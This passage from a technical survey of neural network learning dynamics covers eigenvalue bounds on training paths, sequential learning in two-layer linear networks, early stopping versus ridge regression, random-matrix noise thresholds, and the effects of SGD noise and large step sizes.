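Here $\lVert y\rVert^2$ is close to $\sigma_*^2$ times the sum of the eigenvalues of $K$. For even $i$, the exponent in the first formula should be $i - 2$, since Lemma 1 bounds only the odd-numbered eigenvalues.

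In one example, Mao and colleagues use 50 training examples, $c = 0.2$, $T = 50$, $\sigma_*^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.1$. With a step size close to 1, the lemma implies that the eleventh eigenvalue is at most 7.2% of the first and the twenty-first is at most 1.0%. The initialization term contributes 0.9 percentage points of that 1.0%. In the exact calculation, too, the targets determine the large eigenvalues and the initial weights determine the small ones.

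The second formula is much weaker. From the 24th eigenvalue onwards, it never gives a bound below 5.1%, although the ordering of the eigenvalues already guarantees a bound of about 1%. Weyl's inequality also allows other ways to divide the index between the two parts. For example, the 21st eigenvalue of the target part and the 30th of the initialization part together limit the 50th eigenvalue of the sum to about 0.4%.

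In their numerical survey, Mao and colleagues count the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance, and find that the ratio $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ matters most. When the ratio is above about 9, there is a connected region of training lengths and slopes where the paths need fewer than three dimensions. When the initial weights are large and the slope is small, the paths stay high-dimensional for every training length, because the copies start in very different places. This matches the earlier experiments with deep networks, whose paths were no longer low-dimensional when training started far from the usual initial weights.

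The same formulas cover kernel machines, which replace the products $x_i^\top x_j$ in $K$ with another fixed measure of similarity. Mao and colleagues also pool the paths of $M$ kernel machines with different kernels to imitate a collection of different architectures. The bound then still guarantees exponential decay, but about $M$ times slower.

### Does the bound hold for two layers?

Whitened inputs make a good test because the one-layer model's residual then shrinks at the same rate in all directions, so the predictions move in a straight line from the start to the target. The Gramian of such a path has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Lemma 1, with $\kappa = 1$, bounds the third eigenvalue by $4e^{-\pi^2/\ln 4} \approx 0.32\%$ of the first. Beckermann and Townsend's original formula, which has an elliptic function in place of the logarithm, gives a bound of exactly zero.

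The running example has the same whitened inputs but two layers. Its residual has components $4 - a_1(t)$, $2 - a_2(t)$ and $1 - a_3(t)$, up to sign. The path first runs mainly along the direction of the strongest mode, then turns towards the second and finally the third. The path's Gramian is the integral over time of the residual's outer product with itself.

A rough estimate treats each component as a step that stays at $s_i$ until the half-learning time $t_i$ and then drops to zero. The Gramian then has entries $s_is_j\min(t_i, t_j)$. With half-learning times 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45, its eigenvalues are about 23.1, 3.4 and 1.1, so the third is 4.9% of the first.

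The estimate is too high because the real curves are smooth and overlap. Integrating the exact logistic curves gives eigenvalues of 21.4, 2.33 and 0.45. The table compares the results.

| Path with whitened inputs | Second eigenvalue, share of first | Third eigenvalue, share of first |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, exact | 0 | 0 |
| One layer, Lemma 1 | no information | at most 0.32% |
| Two layers, $a_0 = 0.001$, step estimate | 15% | 4.9% |
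| Two layers, $a_0 = 0.001$, exact | 11% | 2.1% |
| Two layers, $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, exact | 14% | 3.9% |
| Two layers, limit $a_0 \to 0$ | 18% | 6.3% |

So the two-layer path violates the one-layer bound, and by a larger margin when the initial weights are smaller. Lemma 1 covers one-layer models and models with a fixed kernel, and does not describe sequential learning.

The proof fails at its first step, which requires each mode's residual to shrink at a constant rate. In the two-layer network, the rate for mode $i$ is $2a_i(t)$, which rises from 0.002 to 8 for the strongest mode. No constant matrix takes the place of $K$, so the Gramian does not satisfy a Lyapunov equation with constant coefficients.

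Stillfjord expects that, under suitable conditions, results like those for constant coefficients also hold when the coefficients change smoothly. In the simplest case, a fixed matrix is multiplied by a changing number, which would only change how fast the residual moves along the same path. In the two-layer network, the rates rise at different times for different modes, which bends the path.

The limit of small initial weights shows what replaces the condition number. In the rescaled time of Gidel and colleagues' theorem, mode $i$ appears at time $1/s_i$, so the entries of the Gramian become $\min(s_i, s_j)$. For the running example this gives

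$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $3 + \sqrt{7}$, 1 and $3 - \sqrt{7}$. The decay now depends on the singular values of the task, which have no effect on $\kappa$.

The decay also need not be exponential. For a task with 100 modes and singular values 100, 99, ..., 1, the $k$-th eigenvalue of the limiting Gramian is close to $1/(2k-1)^2$ times the first for small $k$. The eleventh is about 0.2% of the first, whereas Lemma 1 with $\kappa = 1$ would limit it to about $10^{-15}$.

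Even so, the five largest eigenvalues of that Gramian make up 96% of the total, so a path that turns 100 times, each time in a new direction, is still close to five-dimensional by this measure. The low-dimensional paths of deep networks are therefore compatible with sequential learning but are not evidence for it. Lemma 1 does not explain these paths either if the networks' kernels change substantially.

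### Gramians for changing kernels

In a nonlinear network, the matrix that plays the role of $K$ is called the tangent kernel. It describes how a change in the weights that corrects one prediction affects the others, and it changes as the weights change. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, define a Gramian that allows for this. For squared loss, let $\Phi(t)$ be the matrix that turns the initial residual into the residual at time $t$, so that $d\Phi/dt = -K(t)\Phi$ in suitable units. Their Gramian is

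$$\mathcal{W} = \int_0^T \Phi^\top K(t)\,\Phi\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I - \Phi(T)^\top\Phi(T)\right).$$

The second equality follows from differentiating $\Phi^\top\Phi$. An eigenvalue of $\mathcal{W}$ is near its maximum of $\frac{1}{2}$ if training has removed nearly all of the initial residual along its eigenvector, and zero if training has removed none. Litman and Guo call the directions with nonzero eigenvalues the signal channel and the rest the reservoir, and use the distinction to study generalization.

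In the running example, the eigenvalues for the three modes at $t = 1.5$ are 99.9%, 31% and 4% of the maximum, so the network fills the signal channel mode by mode.

For a fixed kernel, $\mathcal{W}$ becomes $\frac{1}{2}(I - e^{-2KT})$. Multiplying this by $\sigma_w^2$ gives the continuous-time version of Mao and colleagues' initialization part. The forcing term for $\mathcal{W}$ is $K$, which usually has full rank, so the low-rank argument does not apply. The eigenvalues of $\mathcal{W}$ become more equal as training continues, because they all approach $\frac{1}{2}$.

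Litman and Guo's definition covers networks whose kernels change a lot during training. In one of their experiments, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size and settled at 2.4 times. The Gramian of such a network is well defined, but its definition does not imply a theorem like Lemma 1.

### The spectrum of the hidden layer

Eigenvalue decay can also describe a network's hidden layer at a single moment, using the covariance of the hidden activity over all inputs. With whitened inputs and balanced weights, the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix equal the mode strengths. Sequential learning makes the spectrum steep for a while and then flatter again. In the running example, the first eigenvalue is equal to the third at the start, about 290 times as large at $t \approx 1.2$, and 4 times as large at the end.

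Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, found the same rise and fall for tasks with power-law structure. They solved a very wide two-layer linear network with as many outputs as inputs. Input direction $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$ proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. The inputs and the task are aligned, so the target map multiplies direction $k$ by a weight $\theta_k$, whose square is proportional to $k^{-\beta}$.

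Each eigenvalue of the hidden covariance is the input variance along one direction multiplied by the mean squared first-layer weight for that direction. The decay exponent therefore depends on how much learning has changed the first layer. The last column of the table is for $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

| State of the modes | Squared first-layer weight | Decay exponent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights still dominate | constant | $\alpha$ | 1 |
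| Early learning | proportional to $\lambda_k^2\theta_k^2$ | $3\alpha + \beta$ | 4 |
| Learned mainly by the first layer | proportional to $\theta_k^2$ | $\alpha + \beta$ | 2 |
| Learned by both layers | proportional to $\lvert\theta_k\rvert$ | $\alpha + \beta/2$ | 1.5 |

Early in learning, the first-layer weights grow in proportion to the input-output correlation $\lambda_k\theta_k$, so the differences between modes are largest then. Once a mode has been learned, its first-layer weight depends only on the target $\theta_k$ and on how that factor is split between the layers. If the second layer hardly changes, the first must contribute the whole factor $\theta_k$. If both layers grow together, each contributes about $\sqrt{\theta_k}$.

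The four exponents can appear together in different parts of one spectrum, because strong modes are further along in training than weak ones. This requires a second layer that starts much larger than the first, an output scaling that makes the hidden weights change substantially, and enough modes. The initial weights always dominate for the weakest modes, so their exponent stays at $\alpha$. In the lazy regime, the exponent stays at $\alpha$ for every mode.

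Nakamuta and Teramae also trained a nonlinear network on the same kind of task. Over a limited range of modes, the exponent changed from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \beta$ when the network learned features and stayed at $\alpha$ in the lazy regime. The exact solution assumes unlimited data, infinite width and perfect alignment between the inputs and the task. The nonlinear simulation doesn't assume infinite width or linearity, but it uses the same type of artificial data.

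## When should training stop?

Training should stop after the network has learned the modes that stand out from the noise but before it has learned much of the noise. In a two-layer network with small, equal initial mode strengths, there is a gap between these two events because the half-learning times depend on the singular values. A one-layer model with whitened inputs has no such gap, since it fits signal and noise at the same relative rate.

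### Signal and noise in the running example

Noise in the training targets also enters the input-output correlation matrix:

$$\Sigma_{yx} = W_* + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i x_i^\top ,$$

where $W_*$ is the true map and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in target $i$. Gradient flow eventually fits the whole matrix, noise included. Early stopping means ending training before that happens.

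Suppose that in the running example the modes with singular values 4 and 2 belong to the true map, while the mode with singular value 1 is pure noise. On new data without noise, the loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(4 - a_1)^2 + (2 - a_2)^2 + a_3^2\right].$$

The table follows this test loss for the two-layer network and for a one-layer model that starts from zero.

| Time $t$ | Two-layer strengths | Two-layer test loss | One-layer strengths | One-layer test loss |
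|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.90, 0.34, 0.02 | 1.39 | 3.11, 1.55, 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 4.00, 1.20, 0.05 | 0.32 | 3.46, 1.73, 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 2.7 | 4.00, 1.92, 0.18 | 0.02 | 3.73, 1.87, 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 3.5 | 4.00, 2.00, 0.52 | 0.14 | 3.88, 1.94, 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 5.0 | 4.00, 2.00, 0.96 | 0.46 | 3.97, 1.99, 0.99 | 0.49 |
| End of training | 4, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.50 |

The two-layer network reaches its lowest test loss, about 0.018, at $t \approx 2.62$, but any stopping time between 2.33 and 3.07 keeps the loss below 0.05. The one-layer model multiplies all three modes by the same factor, so it can't remove the noise without losing signal. Its lowest test loss is $10/21 \approx 0.476$, at $t = \ln 21 \approx 3.04$.

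Smaller initial weights or a third layer separate the modes further. With $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, the two-layer network's best test loss falls to about 0.0002, at $t \approx 4.9$. A three-layer network with $a_0 = 0.001$ has a best test loss of about 0.00007, at $t \approx 5.55$. In the limit of small initial weights, choosing a stopping time amounts to choosing the rank in reduced-rank regression.

### The noise edge

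Real noise produces many modes at once. For $d$ whitened inputs, $m$ outputs and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every target, random matrix theory puts the largest singular value of the noise at about

$$\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The noise edge is about the largest singular value that noise alone produces in the input-output correlations. With 100 inputs, 50 outputs and noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, it is 1.71 for 100 examples and 0.85 for 400. If all modes start at the same strength, the network learns those with singular values above the edge before it learns any noise.

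In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli used these learning dynamics to develop a theory of test error. A teacher network, which is a linear map with only a few modes, generates noisy targets for training a student network that may have many more hidden units. They used as many training examples as input dimensions and scaled the noise so that its singular values lie between $1 - \sqrt{A}$ and $1 + \sqrt{A}$, where $A = m/d$ is at most 1.

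The noise also distorts the teacher's modes. In large networks, a teacher mode of strength $\bar s$ appears in the training data with singular value

$$\hat s = \frac{\sqrt{(1 + \bar s^2)(A + \bar s^2)}}{\bar s} \qquad \text{if } \bar s > A^{1/4} .$$

A mode below the threshold $A^{1/4}$ produces no singular value above the noise edge, and the leading singular vectors of the data contain no information about it. If the mode is above the threshold, noise inflates its singular value and tilts its singular vectors away from the true ones. Lampinen and Ganguli measure this tilt by an overlap $O$, the product of the cosine between the true and observed left singular vectors and the cosine between the true and observed right singular vectors.

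If the student has learned the distorted mode to strength $a$, its squared error on that mode is $a^2 - 2a\bar sO + \bar s^2$. This error is smallest at $a = \bar sO$, where it equals $\bar s^2(1 - O^2)$. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, $A = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.84, and the noise edge is 1.71. The formulas then give the following values.

| Teacher strength $\bar s$ | Singular value in the data $\hat s$ | Overlap $O$ | Best student strength | Share of error that remains |
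|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.19 | 0.95 | 3.81 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 1.63 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 92% |

For a teacher with one mode, substituting the best strength into the logistic curve gives the best stopping time:

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{2\hat s}\ln\frac{\hat s/a_0 - 1}{\hat s/(\bar sO) - 1} .$$

With an initial mode strength of $a_0 = 0.001$, the best time to stop training is 1.27 for a signal mode with $\bar s = 4$ and 1.81 for one with $\bar s = 2$. A noise mode at the edge of the noise spectrum reaches half its final strength at 2.18.

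This stopping rule leaves out the noise modes, which is safe only when the initial weights are very small. A student with 50 outputs and at least 50 hidden units has 49 noise modes that grow along with the signal. For $\bar s = 2$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, they would add about 0.39 to a squared error of 1.33 at the predicted stopping time, so stopping earlier would be better. With $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, they would add only about 0.004.

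Lampinen and Ganguli tested the full theory, including the noise modes, on students with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, using teachers with one and three modes. The predicted error curves matched those of aligned students very closely. Randomly initialized students reached almost the same minimum test error, but slightly later. In five-layer networks the delay was much longer, although the minimum still matched. The theory therefore predicts the minimum test error of randomly initialized networks better than it predicts when they reach it, and stopping a deep network of this kind at the predicted time would be too early.

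The best test error depends mainly on the teacher and the noise, not on the size of the student. Extra hidden units let the student represent more noise modes, but those modes are still small at the stopping time.

The theory also explains why networks take longer to start fitting random targets than structured ones. Replacing the targets with random numbers of the same variance spreads the signal over all the modes. For teacher strengths 4 and 2 in the setting above, this lowers the largest singular value from 4.19 to about 2.02 and, with $a_0 = 0.001$, raises the first half-learning time from 1.00 to 1.88.

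No single stopping time is best for every mode when there are several signal modes. When the mode with teacher strength 2 reaches its best strength of 1.63, the mode with teacher strength 4 has already passed its best strength of 3.81 and settled at 4.19. Lampinen and Ganguli show that computing the singular values directly and shrinking each to its own best value always does at least as well as early stopping. In this example, early stopping gives an error about 5% higher than shrinkage, even without counting the noise modes.

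### As many examples as parameters

When the inputs are not exactly white, overfitting can also come from directions that the training inputs barely cover. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, analyzed this effect in a one-layer model with $N$ inputs, one output and $P$ random examples. The input distribution is white, but a finite sample from it has unequal variances. From zero initial weights, the expected squared error in a direction with sample variance $\lambda$ is

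$$\sigma_w^2\, e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the true weights and $\sigma^2$ that of the noise. The signal that the model still lacks shrinks over time, while the noise that it has fitted grows towards $\sigma^2/\lambda$. Directions with little variance collect the most noise, but they also learn slowest, which is why stopping early helps.

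Overtraining does the most harm when the number of examples equals the number of parameters, because the sample variances then come arbitrarily close to zero. With more examples, all the variances stay well above zero, and with fewer, some are exactly zero and the rest stay well above it. The table gives the expected test error for $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, including the 0.2 from noise in the test targets.

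| Examples per parameter | Full training | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Ridge regression penalizes the squared size of the weights, and with the best penalty it is the optimal method for this model. Advani and Saxe found that stopping training at the best time came within 3% of ridge regression's performance at this noise level, so early stopping removes the peak almost entirely.

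Weights never move in directions with zero sample variance, which Advani and Saxe call the frozen subspace. With half as many examples as parameters, half of the directions are frozen. They add no overfitting, but they keep their initial weights. If those weights are as large as the true ones, the error from the frozen directions doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, and no stopping time can reduce it. Small initial weights therefore help generalization even in a model with no sequence of modes. Liao and Couillet (2018), in *The Dynamics of Learning*, reached similar conclusions for a one-layer model that separates two classes of data. Overfitting grew worse as the number of examples approached the dimension, and random initial weights could raise the error rate.

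Cleaner data justify longer training, but only logarithmically. For a direction with variance $\lambda$, stopping matches the best ridge penalty at

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 5 to 50 increases this stopping time from 1.8 to 3.9. The same rule gives the one-layer stopping time of $\ln 21$ in the running example, where the squared signal is 20 times the squared noise.

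Advani and Saxe extended the analysis to deep linear networks with one output. In their reduced equations, depth changes the learning speed of all input directions by the same factor, so they expected early stopping to work about as well as in the one-layer model. Depth can separate strong modes from noise modes the way it does in the running example only if the network has several outputs.

### Stopping and ridge regression

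For one-layer models, early stopping and ridge regression have nearly the same effect. By time $t$, gradient flow has learned a share $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of a direction with variance $\lambda$, while ridge regression with penalty $\mu$ retains a share $\lambda/(\lambda + \mu)$. The two are comparable when $\mu = 1/t$. The shares are then 0.095 and 0.091 at $\lambda t = 0.1$, 0.63 and 0.50 at $\lambda t = 1$, and 0.99995 and 0.91 at $\lambda t = 10$.

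Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, turned this likeness into a bound on risk, the expected squared error of the estimated weights. At $\mu = 1/t$, the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge regression, at every time and for any set of inputs. The proof compares the methods one direction at a time:

- The unlearned share of the signal is never larger under gradient flow, because $e^{-x} \le 1/(1+x)$.
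- The learned share, which also multiplies the noise, is at most 1.2985 times as large, because $1 - e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,x/(1+x)$.
- Risk depends on the squares of these shares, and $1.2985^2 \approx 1.6862$.

For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the same bound only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. On that average, the lowest risk from early stopping is between 1 and 1.2147 times the lowest risk from ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 input variables, the ratio was 1.0036.

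No method can do better than ridge regression in this average comparison, because ridge regression is optimal when the weights have no preferred direction. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) similarly finds that the best explicit penalty can be nearly statistically efficient, while the best stopping time cannot.

The comparison between early stopping and ridge regression changes when the true weights favour some directions. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that the risk of well-timed stopping is at most a constant times that of ridge regression, for a broad class of problems with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio. They assumed more about the inputs than Ali and colleagues, whose constant was 1.69, and their own constant can be larger.

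Early stopping can also be much better than ridge regression, because training removes the error in strong directions exponentially fast, while ridge regression keeps shrinking the estimate along them. Suppose the input variances fall as $1/i^2$ and the target lies mostly along the high-variance inputs. For one class of such tasks, the bounds of Wu and colleagues imply that the error falls as $n^{-8/9}$ with early stopping but no faster than $n^{-4/5}$ with ridge regression, even with the best penalty.

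With whitened inputs, ridge regression multiplies every mode by the same factor, as the one-layer model does. Its best test loss in the running example is therefore also 0.476, about 26 times that of the two-layer network. The optimality result for ridge regression assumes a target with no preferred structure, but here the signal is concentrated in a few strong modes. Only the two-layer network multiplies strong and weak modes by different factors.

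In practice, the best stopping time is unknown, so practitioners usually monitor the error on held-out data. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, derived a rule that needs no held-out data. It applies to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, where it achieves the best possible rate for several classes of functions. In their simulations, it compared favourably with a rule based on held-out data. A two-layer network needs a different rule, because its kernel changes during training.

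### A stopping theorem for wide random networks

Tu and colleagues proved that early stopping recovers a low-rank target in two-layer networks with random weights. Their target is a $d \times d$ matrix of fixed rank $K$, with singular values $a_1d, \dots, a_Kd$. The training data are this matrix with noise added to every entry, for example with variance 1.

This noise has a total squared size of about $d^2$, comparable to the signal's. But it is spread over $d$ modes, each with a singular value of at most about $2\sqrt{d}$, far below the signal's singular values. A fit that keeps only the $K$ strongest modes therefore leaves out nearly all the noise.

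Whether training finds such a fit depends on $\sigma^2w$, where $w$ is the width and $\sigma^2$ now stands for the variance of the initial weights. Tu and colleagues let both change as powers of $d$, with $w$ growing faster than $d$ and the initial output staying small. The theorem then distinguishes two cases:

- **Lazy.** If $\sigma^2w$ grows faster than $d$, the mean squared test error per entry stays above a positive constant at all times. The network shrinks signal and noise together, so with $a_1 = 4$, $a_2 = 2$ and unit noise, the error cannot fall below about $20/21$.
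- **Active.** If $\sigma^2w$ grows more slowly than $d$, there is a stopping time, of order $d\ln d$ divided by the step size, at which the error per entry goes to zero as $d$ grows.

For small steps, the theorem bounds the error in the active case by a constant times

$$\sigma^4w + \frac{\sigma^4w^2\ln^2 d}{d^2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\sigma^2w}{d} .$$

In one of the simulations, $w = d^{2.25}$ and $\sigma^2 = d^{-1.85}$. The largest term is then $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the bound is a tenth as large for a matrix with 100 times as many rows and columns. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem does not predict a test error for any particular network.

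The proved stopping time also depends on the gaps between the signal's singular values. One of its terms is five times as large for $a$ values of 4, 2.2 and 2 as for 4, 3 and 2. In the simulation, the test error was lowest during a short period after the signal modes had converged and before the other modes had grown. Smaller initial weights lowered the minimum test error, but training took longer to reach it.

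### A signal that appears and disappears

A one-layer model can also have a limited window for stopping if its inputs have unequal variances. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) studied when the largest eigenvalue of $W + W^\top$ separates from the eigenvalues due to noise, where $W$ is a square weight matrix trained on a teacher with a single mode of strength $\theta$. Once it separates, its eigenvector contains measurable information about the teacher.

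In their main example, half of the input directions have variance 1 and half have variance 0.01. The model learns the high-variance directions in about 1 unit of time and the others in about 100. The fitted noise in a low-variance direction grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1 - e^{-0.01t}}{0.1} ,$$

which is 0.1 at $t = 1$, 6.3 at $t = 100$ and 10 in the end. In a high-variance direction it never exceeds 1. The teacher therefore becomes visible through the high-variance directions, and noise from the low-variance directions can later hide it again.

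Coeurdoux and colleagues describe three outcomes, depending on the signal's strength $\theta$. A weak signal never becomes visible, a strong one becomes visible and stays visible, and an intermediate one, such as $\theta = 6$ in their example, becomes visible but later disappears. With as many examples as input dimensions, the weakest signal that becomes visible has $\theta \approx 1.69$. With one example per 100 dimensions, this minimum rises to about 41.

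They derive the condition for a signal to be visible at each time, but conjecture that these are the only possible outcomes. They show that when the input variances are nearly equal, the detection threshold only falls over time, so a signal that has appeared does not disappear. The window therefore has a different cause from the one in the running example, where the inputs are white and the second layer separates signal from noise.

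Their best stopping time maximizes the overlap between the leading eigenvector and the teacher, which is not the same as minimizing test error. The window also appeared in simulations with a continuous range of input variances and in a two-layer tanh network. In a small attention model, some eigenvalues separated from the noise although their eigenvectors were unrelated to the teacher, so a separate eigenvalue alone does not prove that a network has learned the signal.

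### What a single step can learn

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, examined the extreme case of stopping after one gradient step. They trained a very wide, single-output deep linear network for one step, then fitted a ridge regression to the activity of one hidden layer. They wanted to know whether these features predict better than the network's initial ones.

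One step adds a single new direction to each layer's features, aligned with the correlation between inputs and targets. For the same step size, the change is 5 times as strong in the second hidden layer as in the first, and 14 times as strong in the third. In the ridge regression, it scales all predictions up by the same factor, which undoes part of the shrinkage but also amplifies noise.

This helps only if the inputs have a strong direction that matters for the target. Bhandarkar and Hanin gave one input direction an extra variance $\gamma$ and let $\rho$ measure how well the target aligns with it. With $\psi$ examples per input dimension ($\psi < 1$) and noise variance $\sigma^2$, they proved that one step can beat every ridge regression on the initial features if

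$$r^2 < \gamma(1+\gamma)\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2} < r^3, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{1 + \gamma\psi}{1 - \psi} .$$

For $\psi = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 10$, the ratio $\rho^2/\sigma^2$ must lie between 0.13 and 0.48. For $\gamma = 0.25$, it must exceed 5.5. If the inputs are white, or the target is unrelated to the strong direction, one step never beats the best ridge regression on the initial features. These results do not cover the later stages of training, when a network with several outputs separates its modes.

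### When no stopping time works

Early stopping relies on the network learning the signal before the noise. If a signal mode is weaker than a noise mode, the network learns the noise first. Suppose the modes with singular values 4 and 1 in the running example were signal and the mode with singular value 2 were noise. The best stopping time would be about 1.43, with a test loss of 0.53, and the network would have learned almost none of the weaker signal mode by then. Training to the end would recover that mode but raise the test loss to 2.

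Below Lampinen and Ganguli's threshold, the data's leading modes contain no trace of the signal, so a better stopping time cannot help. Adding examples can help because it lowers the noise edge. Lampinen and Ganguli show that training on a related task with a stronger signal can also help if the two tasks depend on similar input directions.

When signal and noise have close singular values, the network learns them too close together in time for early stopping to separate them well. With a signal mode at 2.2, a noise mode at 2 and $a_0 = 0.001$, the best test loss is 0.77, about 32% of its initial value, compared with less than 1% in the running example. A one-layer model would do worse, with a best test loss of 1.10. At depth 2, only extremely small initial weights would separate values this close.

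A noise mode that starts far enough ahead of a stronger signal mode is learned first, so any stopping time that keeps the signal also keeps the noise. Strongly unbalanced initial weights remove the gap between learning times by making all modes grow together.

Early stopping is not always the best method, even for one-layer regression. Wu and colleagues constructed tasks with one useful input direction and a very large number of weak ones. On these tasks, gradient descent with the best stopping time has an error of at least order $n^{-0.2}$, while a single pass through the data achieves order $(\ln n)/n$.

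### Eigenvalue decay and test error

Mao and colleagues' bound on eigenvalue decay limits how many directions a one-layer model's training path covers, but it does not bound the test error. The Gramian in their proof depends on the training targets, including their noise, and a path towards pure noise can be as low-dimensional as a path towards the signal. For example, if a one-layer model with whitened inputs trains on pure noise targets, its path is straight and the eigenvalues decay as fast as possible, but the test loss rises from the start.

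Slower eigenvalue decay can even accompany better generalization. In the running example, the eigenvalues of the two-layer path decay more slowly than those of the one-layer path because the two-layer network learns signal and noise at different times. This timing difference also allows early stopping to reach a test loss of 0.018 instead of 0.476.

Fast decay implies that a few coordinates describe the training predictions well. A least-squares fit within a $k$-dimensional space of predictions chosen before seeing the targets would pick up noise of only about $k\sigma^2/n$ per training example. This estimate does not apply to the space that contains a training path, because that space depends on the noisy targets. A bound on test error would also need to show how much signal and noise lie along each direction of the path.

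## Does the timeline hold for other optimizers and for nonlinear networks?

The noise of small training batches does not change the order of learning, and neither do moderately large step sizes when the weights are aligned. The order reverses under spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the Muon optimizer, so the weakest modes finish first. For nonlinear networks, theorists have proved staged learning only in simplified models. In experiments on images, networks often learn high-variance directions first, but a one-layer model does the same, and convolutional image generators do not show this order.

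### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples instead of the whole data set. On average the steps match those of gradient descent, but individual steps scatter around that average. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled this scatter with a stochastic differential equation, which adds continuous random jolts to gradient flow. They assumed white Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, and weights that stay balanced and aligned throughout training. The jolts then give the strength $a$ of a mode a variance per unit time of

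$$D(a) = \beta L^2\left(2(s-a)^2 + \sigma^2\right)a^{4-4/L},$$

where $\beta$ is the step size divided by the batch size and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets.

With two layers and no target noise, the scatter is $8\beta a^2(s-a)^2$. It is zero before the network starts learning a mode and after it finishes. It peaks at the half-learning time, when $a = s/2$; with four layers, the peak moves to $a = 0.6s$. Noise cannot shorten the first plateau by pushing the network off the saddle, because every example has zero gradient when all the weights are zero.

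Noise also slightly changes a mode's average growth. For two layers, Corlouer and colleagues give this extra drift as $2\beta(s-a)$, which would push a mode upwards even from zero, and that cannot be right if the gradients vanish there. A direct calculation with two equal weights gives $2\beta a(s-a)^2$ instead. With this correction, a small mode typically grows at rate $2s(1-\beta s)$ rather than $2s$.

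In the running example, a step size of 0.005 and a batch size of 1 would therefore lengthen the wait by about 2% for the strongest mode and 0.5% for the weakest. Random variation between runs would be larger, with standard deviations of roughly 0.10, 0.14 and 0.19 in the half-learning times, but still too small to change the order. These estimates treat each mode in isolation.

Real noise links the modes, because a single example can activate two input directions at once. Corlouer and colleagues measured these links in networks that started from small random weights. Most stayed small, but a few peaked while the network was learning a mode. The equation for separate modes therefore relies on an assumption that holds only approximately during training.

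The evidence that the order holds under stochastic gradient descent comes from simulations. Networks with two or four layers were trained on the standard task, which had 12 inputs, 12 outputs and singular values 1, 0.7 and 0.4, and a six-layer network was trained to learn five modes. All of them learned the modes from strongest to weakest, and the measured scatter along each mode peaked before the network had fully learned that mode. The height of the peak was proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the batch size, as the formula predicts.

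Corlouer and colleagues also observed that stochastic gradient descent typically learned more slowly than gradient descent, but they did not report by how much. The only two times they gave were 200 units for actual stochastic gradient descent to learn all the modes and 30 units for a simulation of the stochastic differential equation. This gap shows that the equation predicts the order of learning much better than the timing, but it does not measure the effect of noise.

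With noisy targets, the modes never settle completely. At depth 2, each strength eventually fluctuates around its final value with a variance of about $\beta\sigma^2s$. For $\beta = 0.005$ and $\sigma = 1$, the strongest mode in the running example would fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.14.

### Large step sizes

Practitioners often choose steps so large that training is barely stable. Gradient descent stops converging to a minimum of the loss when the step size $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature there. In many networks, the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers around that value. Researchers call this behavior the edge of stability.

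In a deep linear network with balanced weights, each learned mode contributes a curvature of $Ls^{2-2/L}$. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* that a mode can keep oscillating once the step size exceeds $2/(Ls^{2-2/L})$. At depth 2 this limit is $1/s$, so the modes of the running example have limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the strongest mode is the first to oscillate as the step size increases.

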